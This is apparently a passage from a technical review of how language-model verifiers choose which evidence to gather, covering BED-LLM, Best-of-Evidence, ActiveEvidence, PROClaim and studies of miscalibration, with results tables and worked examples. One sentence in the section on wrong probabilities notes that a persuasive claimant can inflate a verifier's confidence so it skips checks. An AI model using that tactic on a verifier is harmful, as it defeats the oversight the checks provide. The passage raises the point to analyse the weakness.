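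The method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a question. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates, in percent, with 100 hidden answers in each category.

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Picked the question it judged most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
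| Most uncertain reply | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Information gain, without discarding contradicted answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Information gain, full method | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The method in the fourth row applied the right formula to the model's raw beliefs, and on animals and things it did worse than asking directly. The model kept listing answers that earlier replies had ruled out and became confident too soon. The list of possible answers therefore mattered at least as much as the scoring rule.

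### When the unknown is whether a claim is true

Knowing that the hidden animal is a horse is enough to predict the reply to almost any question about it, so the earlier replies add nothing. Knowing that a claim is false helps much less in predicting the contents of the next document. Choudhury and colleagues therefore advise that when the unknown is a yes-or-no hypothesis, the model's prediction of the next reply should be based on the earlier replies as well as the hypothesis.

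Suppose a news article supports a claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A verifier that starts at 50% moves to 70% after one supporting article, and to 84% after a second, independent one. If the second article copied the first, the probability should stay at 70%. A verifier that ignores the first article when predicting the second will spend a query on the copy and then count the same evidence twice.

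### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM needs many model calls for every question, so later work trains the model to ask informative questions directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain as part of the training reward. This more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, and each game needed less than 4% of BED-LLM's computation. In its tests with a 14-billion-parameter model, BED-LLM did worse on animals than the untrained model asking directly. Choudhury and colleagues had seen large gains from BED-LLM even with an 8-billion-parameter model, so small size alone doesn't explain this failure.

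Both methods take their probabilities from the model that asks the questions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses GPT-5 to supply the probability of each reply for a fixed list of 200 animals. A much smaller model is then rewarded for the information gain calculated from these probabilities. The trained model outperformed BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM.

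They also tested whether the skill carried over to medical questioning after training on guessing games about diseases. With five questions per patient, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 skin cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because they amount to four and five more correct diagnoses.

Planning ahead can help here too. *CA-BED* (2026) plans over several turns of a conversation and reports success rates 21.8 points above direct prompting, with an average of 1.8 more turns. Kriz and colleagues found that, on a version of CUBE-NM written in ordinary language, a model rewarded for two steps learned to ask for the context first. Looking ahead helped less in 20 Questions.

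### Bits of information and better verdicts

In the earlier four-class example, one query gave the verifier information about a claim without making its verdict more accurate. The *value of information* is how much a check is expected to improve the result of a decision.

Suppose a model claims that a supplier holds a safety certificate, and the verifier thinks the claim is 75% likely to be true. The verifier can check one of two lists. The register contains 60% of certified suppliers and no uncertified ones. The refusals list contains 20% of uncertified suppliers and no certified ones.

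There is a 45% chance that the supplier is on the register, which would prove the claim. If it isn't, the probability of the claim falls to 55% and the verifier still accepts, so checking the register can't change the verdict. There is a 5% chance that the supplier is on the refusals list, in which case the verifier rejects a claim it would have accepted. If the supplier isn't on that list, the probability of the claim rises to 79%.

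| Check | Information gain | Accuracy | Average loss if wrong acceptance is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 75% | 0.50 |
| Register | 0.26 bits | 75% | 0.30 |
| Refusals list | 0.11 bits | 80% | 0.40 |

A rule that maximises information gain selects the register, which is useless if both kinds of error are equally bad. In the last column, a wrong rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong acceptance as a loss of 2. The verifier should then accept the claim only if its probability of being true is above 67%, so failing to find the supplier on the register changes the verdict. This makes the register the better check, although its information gain is the same in both cases.

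The two measures are still related. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, prove an upper limit on how much new evidence can improve the choice of one answer from several:

improvement in the chance of being right ≤ √(0.35 × bits of new information)

A check that provides little information therefore can't improve accuracy by much. Evidence that adds 0.01 bits, for example, can improve it by at most 5.9 percentage points.

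### Best-of-Evidence, step by step

Best-of-Evidence applies the value of information to questions about medical images. A model answers each question 16 times, and the method picks one of the answers. A whole answer is hard to judge reliably, but some of its claims are easier to check.

1. **Candidates.** Each answer receives a starting score based on how often it occurs. With no budget, the method returns the most common answer.
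2. **Claims.** The method extracts claims about, for example, the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. It records whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't address it, so one check can raise some candidates and lower others.
3. **Prices.** A simple check against a vocabulary or the image's metadata uses 1 unit of the budget. Asking a larger model about one claim uses 4, and asking it about a whole answer uses 8.
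4. **Value.** For each affordable check, the method works out the highest candidate score after each possible result. It averages these, subtracts the current highest score, and divides by the price.
5. **Stopping.** It buys the check with the highest value per unit, updates the scores and repeats. It stops when no check fits the remaining budget or the best value per unit is too low.

The size of each update depends on how well that type of check distinguishes right answers from wrong ones:

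D = 0.5 + ½ × [P(answer right | check supports it) − P(answer right | check contradicts it)]

A supporting result adds ln(D / (1 − D)) to the log-odds of a candidate's score, and a contradicting result subtracts the same amount. A check with D = 0.5 has no effect.

Suppose the leading candidate describes the image as a CT scan and has a score of 0.55, while the other describes it as an MRI scan and has a score of 0.50. A check of the scan type has a D of 0.624 and uses 1 unit of the budget. If the result is CT, the scores become 0.67 and 0.38. If it is MRI, they become 0.42 and 0.62. If both results are equally likely, the highest score after the check averages 0.647, a gain of 0.097 per unit. A check of the leader's whole answer has a D of 0.715 but uses 8 units, which reduces its value to about 0.01 per unit. The method therefore checks the scan type first.

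This calculation is approximate because the scores are not calibrated probabilities and the method uses average result frequencies for each type of check. It can give a positive value to a useless check. Suppose both candidates say the image shows a chest, and checks of this type confirm a claim 80% of the time. The check moves both candidates in the same direction and cannot change which one leads. An exact calculation would give it a value of zero, but with the same D of 0.624, the formula gives it 0.07.

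Checking shared claims can save many queries in principle. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no facts, six perfect checks, one per fact, identify the right candidate. Checking whole candidates one at a time would take 60 queries to exceed a 95% chance of success.

### Small gains from weak checks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four collections of medical questions with a budget of 16 units. They compared it with choosing the most common answer and with checking individual claims at random. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

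| Collection | Questions | Most common answer, accuracy | Change from most common answer | Change from random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | 63.3% | +0.26 (−0.47 to 0.99) | +1.11 (0.43 to 1.80) |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | 29.3% | +0.43 (0.05 to 0.81) | +0.29 (−0.09 to 0.68) |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | 36.4% | +0.58 (0.19 to 0.97) | +0.22 (−0.18 to 0.61) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 33.4% | +0.40 (−0.15 to 0.95) | +0.35 (−0.20 to 0.90) |

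Best-of-Evidence clearly beat random checks only on VQA-Med, where random checks did worse than gathering no evidence. The comparison is also uneven, because only Best-of-Evidence could check whole answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed that option on MedXpertQA-MM, its lead over random checks shrank from 0.35 percentage points to 0.15, which is three questions out of 2,000.

The checks were the main problem. When the larger model judged a single claim, D was between 0.502 and 0.539. At 0.514, the figure for MedXpertQA-MM, an answer the check supports is only 2.8 percentage points more likely to be right than one it contradicts. Some vocabulary checks had a D as low as 0.275, so answers they supported were more often wrong. Checks of whole answers did better, at 0.608 to 0.715, but each used half the budget. Zhang and colleagues estimated D from the same questions they used for testing,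 so the results may look slightly better than they would on new questions.

Choosing better checks can't help if every candidate answer is wrong. On MedXpertQA-MM, the most common answer was wrong for 1,333 questions, and 706 of these had no correct candidate. Best-of-Evidence corrected 20 of the other 627, but it also replaced 12 right answers with wrong ones.

### Learning which images to buy

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveEvidence*, report larger gains on a task where an agent starts without the evidence it needs. The agent receives a question and an average of 19.5 candidate images, but at first sees only details such as their size and format. It can buy a preview or a full image, answer, or abstain. It learns from 384 training cases how much each image improves the answer and how that changes when it also has another image.

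The next table shows results on 128 test cases.

| Method | Task score | Image calls per case | Visual tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.687 | 0 | 0 |
| Random images | 0.731 | 2.91 | 477,000 |
| Value of information, one step at a time | 0.811 | 2.13 | 350,000 |
| Always acquires images | 0.817 | 4.93 | 809,000 |
| Recurrent network | 0.828 | 1.82 | 299,000 |
| ActiveEvidence | 0.842 | 1.74 | 287,000 |

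Choosing images carefully was much better than choosing them at random. Always acquiring images found more of the helpful evidence than ActiveEvidence did (95% against 87%) but scored lower, presumably because the extra images distracted or misled the model. The ranking of the best methods is less certain, because ActiveEvidence beat one-step value of information by about four test cases and the recurrent network by about two.

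ActiveEvidence also produces a certificate when it chooses an action. Calculating every interaction between images would take too long, so it keeps upper and lower limits for those it has not calculated. It stops once the remaining interactions can no longer change its choice by more than a set tolerance. This reduced the number of slow calculations from 191.4 to 19.6 per decision, and the choice matched the full calculation 99.2% of the time. But the certificate holds only relative to the learned score, so if that score overvalues an irrelevant image, the certified choice will be wrong.

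### Retrieval and opposition in one system

In both of these systems, a single controller decides which evidence to gather. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a claim-checking system in which two opposed language models can request evidence.

The system breaks a claim into separate statements and retrieves medical abstracts about each. One model argues for the claim and another argues against it. In every round, each side identifies missing evidence and proposes a search, which a third model refines. The system adds new passages to a shared pool only if they differ enough from those already there. The two sides then swap roles and debate again, and three judge models vote on the verdict. The filter measures novelty instead of information gain, so it can admit passages that are irrelevant to the claim.

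PROClaim reached 81.7% on 120 COVID-19 claims from the Check-COVID dataset, 10.0 points above a standard debate with retrieval. Chowdhury and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time, a procedure called *ablation*.

| System | Accuracy | Average number of evidence items |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5-mini call with retrieval | 85.8% | 19.3 |
| PROClaim | 81.7% | 67.5 |
| Without self-reflection | 80.8% | 81.5 |
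| One DeepSeek-V3.2 call with retrieval | 80.0% | 18.5 |
| With one judge instead of three | 78.3% | 68.8 |
| Without swapping roles | 77.5% | 54.0 |
| Without retrieval during the debate | 74.2% | 37.5 |
| Standard debate | 71.7% | 12.1 |

Removing retrieval during the debate lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, the largest of the four drops. The drops add up to 15.8 points, more than the 10-point lead over standard debate, so the 7.5 points are not retrieval's share of that lead. The total can exceed the lead when parts depend on each other. If two parts add 10 points together and nothing separately, removing either loses all 10.

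Besides changing retrieval, the ablation also cut the maximum length of each debate from ten rounds to three and switched off early stopping, so the 7.5 points measure the combined effect of all these changes. The new settings alone can explain why Chowdhury and colleagues found longer debates without retrieval (6.00 rounds instead of 5.47), since two debates of exactly three rounds total 6.00.

With 120 claims, 7.5 percentage points is nine claims. Three runs of the full system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%. These scores vary by more than the effect of any ablation. The 81.7% in the table comes from a majority vote across the runs.

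None of the ablations removes the opponent, so they can't show what the opponent contributed. The closest comparison is the single GPT-5-mini call, which had retrieval but no debate and got five more claims right than PROClaim. A better test would use the same judges with and without an opponent, and with and without new searches, keeping the number of rounds and passages equal.

The accuracy figures also depend on PROClaim's rule that an "inconclusive" verdict counts as support for the claim, since the opponent has to refute it. This rule favours completeness over soundness, because a false claim passes whenever the search finds too little evidence against it.

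### When the verifier's probabilities are wrong

A verifier that chooses its own queries uses its own probabilities to decide what to check and when to stop. If it assigns a claim a 99% probability of being true, even a perfect check appears to improve its accuracy by at most one percentage point. It may therefore stop without running the checks that could expose its overconfidence, although its real accuracy on such claims might be 75%. A persuasive claimant can exploit this by raising the verifier's confidence before the verifier chooses any checks.

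*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) studies a simple version of this choice, in which a model either answers at once or searches first and receives a slightly smaller reward. Suppose searching reduces the reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.9 and makes the model right 80% of the time. The expected reward from searching is then 0.72, so the model should answer immediately only if its chance of being right exceeds 72%. A model that is right 60% of the time without searching, but whose confidence is 85%, will skip the search and receive an average reward of 0.60.

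Several measurements suggest that such errors are common. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's own. A verifier may therefore be too sure of its own first guess.

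*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found Brier scores above 0.25 when language models chose experiments. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score exactly 0.25. In 35% of batches, the models also selected none of the options they had rated most probable. Better probabilities may therefore not be enough if the model doesn't act on them.

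Models also combine evidence with their earlier beliefs incorrectly. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the result with a weight w on the model's initial odds:

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × strength of the new evidence

Bayes' rule requires w = 1, but the weights measured on arithmetic problems were between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours its own answer over another by 9 to 1, then receives evidence that favours the other answer by 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, it should still favour its own answer by 2.25 to 1. With a weight of 0.4, its initial odds count as only 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, so the 4 to 1 evidence outweighs them and the model switches to the other answer.

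In some tests on logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. A system that checks answers should therefore apply the results by a fixed rule where it can, instead of relying on the model to use them.

Judging when the evidence is sufficient is also difficult, and *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026) identifies it as a central bottleneck for models that pay for passages. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that models overuse even relevant tools, so a miscalibrated model can also waste its budget on unnecessary checks.

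Taking the probabilities from another model helps only if that model considers the right possibilities. When Kriz and colleagues calculated rewards from a list of 100 mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" had an information gain of about zero. The model trained on those rewards did worse than the untrained one on animals that weren't mammals. Similarly, if a verifier's list of possible errors omits the one the claimant made, the verifier will undervalue the check that would find it.

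*Value of Information* (2026) describes a method in which a model states its probabilities, then states them again assuming each possible reply to a question. The new probabilities, weighted by how likely each reply is, should average to the original ones. This is easy to check and requires no correct answers. Suppose a model gives a claim a 60% probability and considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. If it would move to 90% after "yes" and 50% after "no", the average is 70%, so its estimate of the question's value is unreliable. Probabilities can pass this test and still be inaccurate. To measure their accuracy, the verifier needs some cases with known answers, including cases in which it was confident enough to stop without checking.
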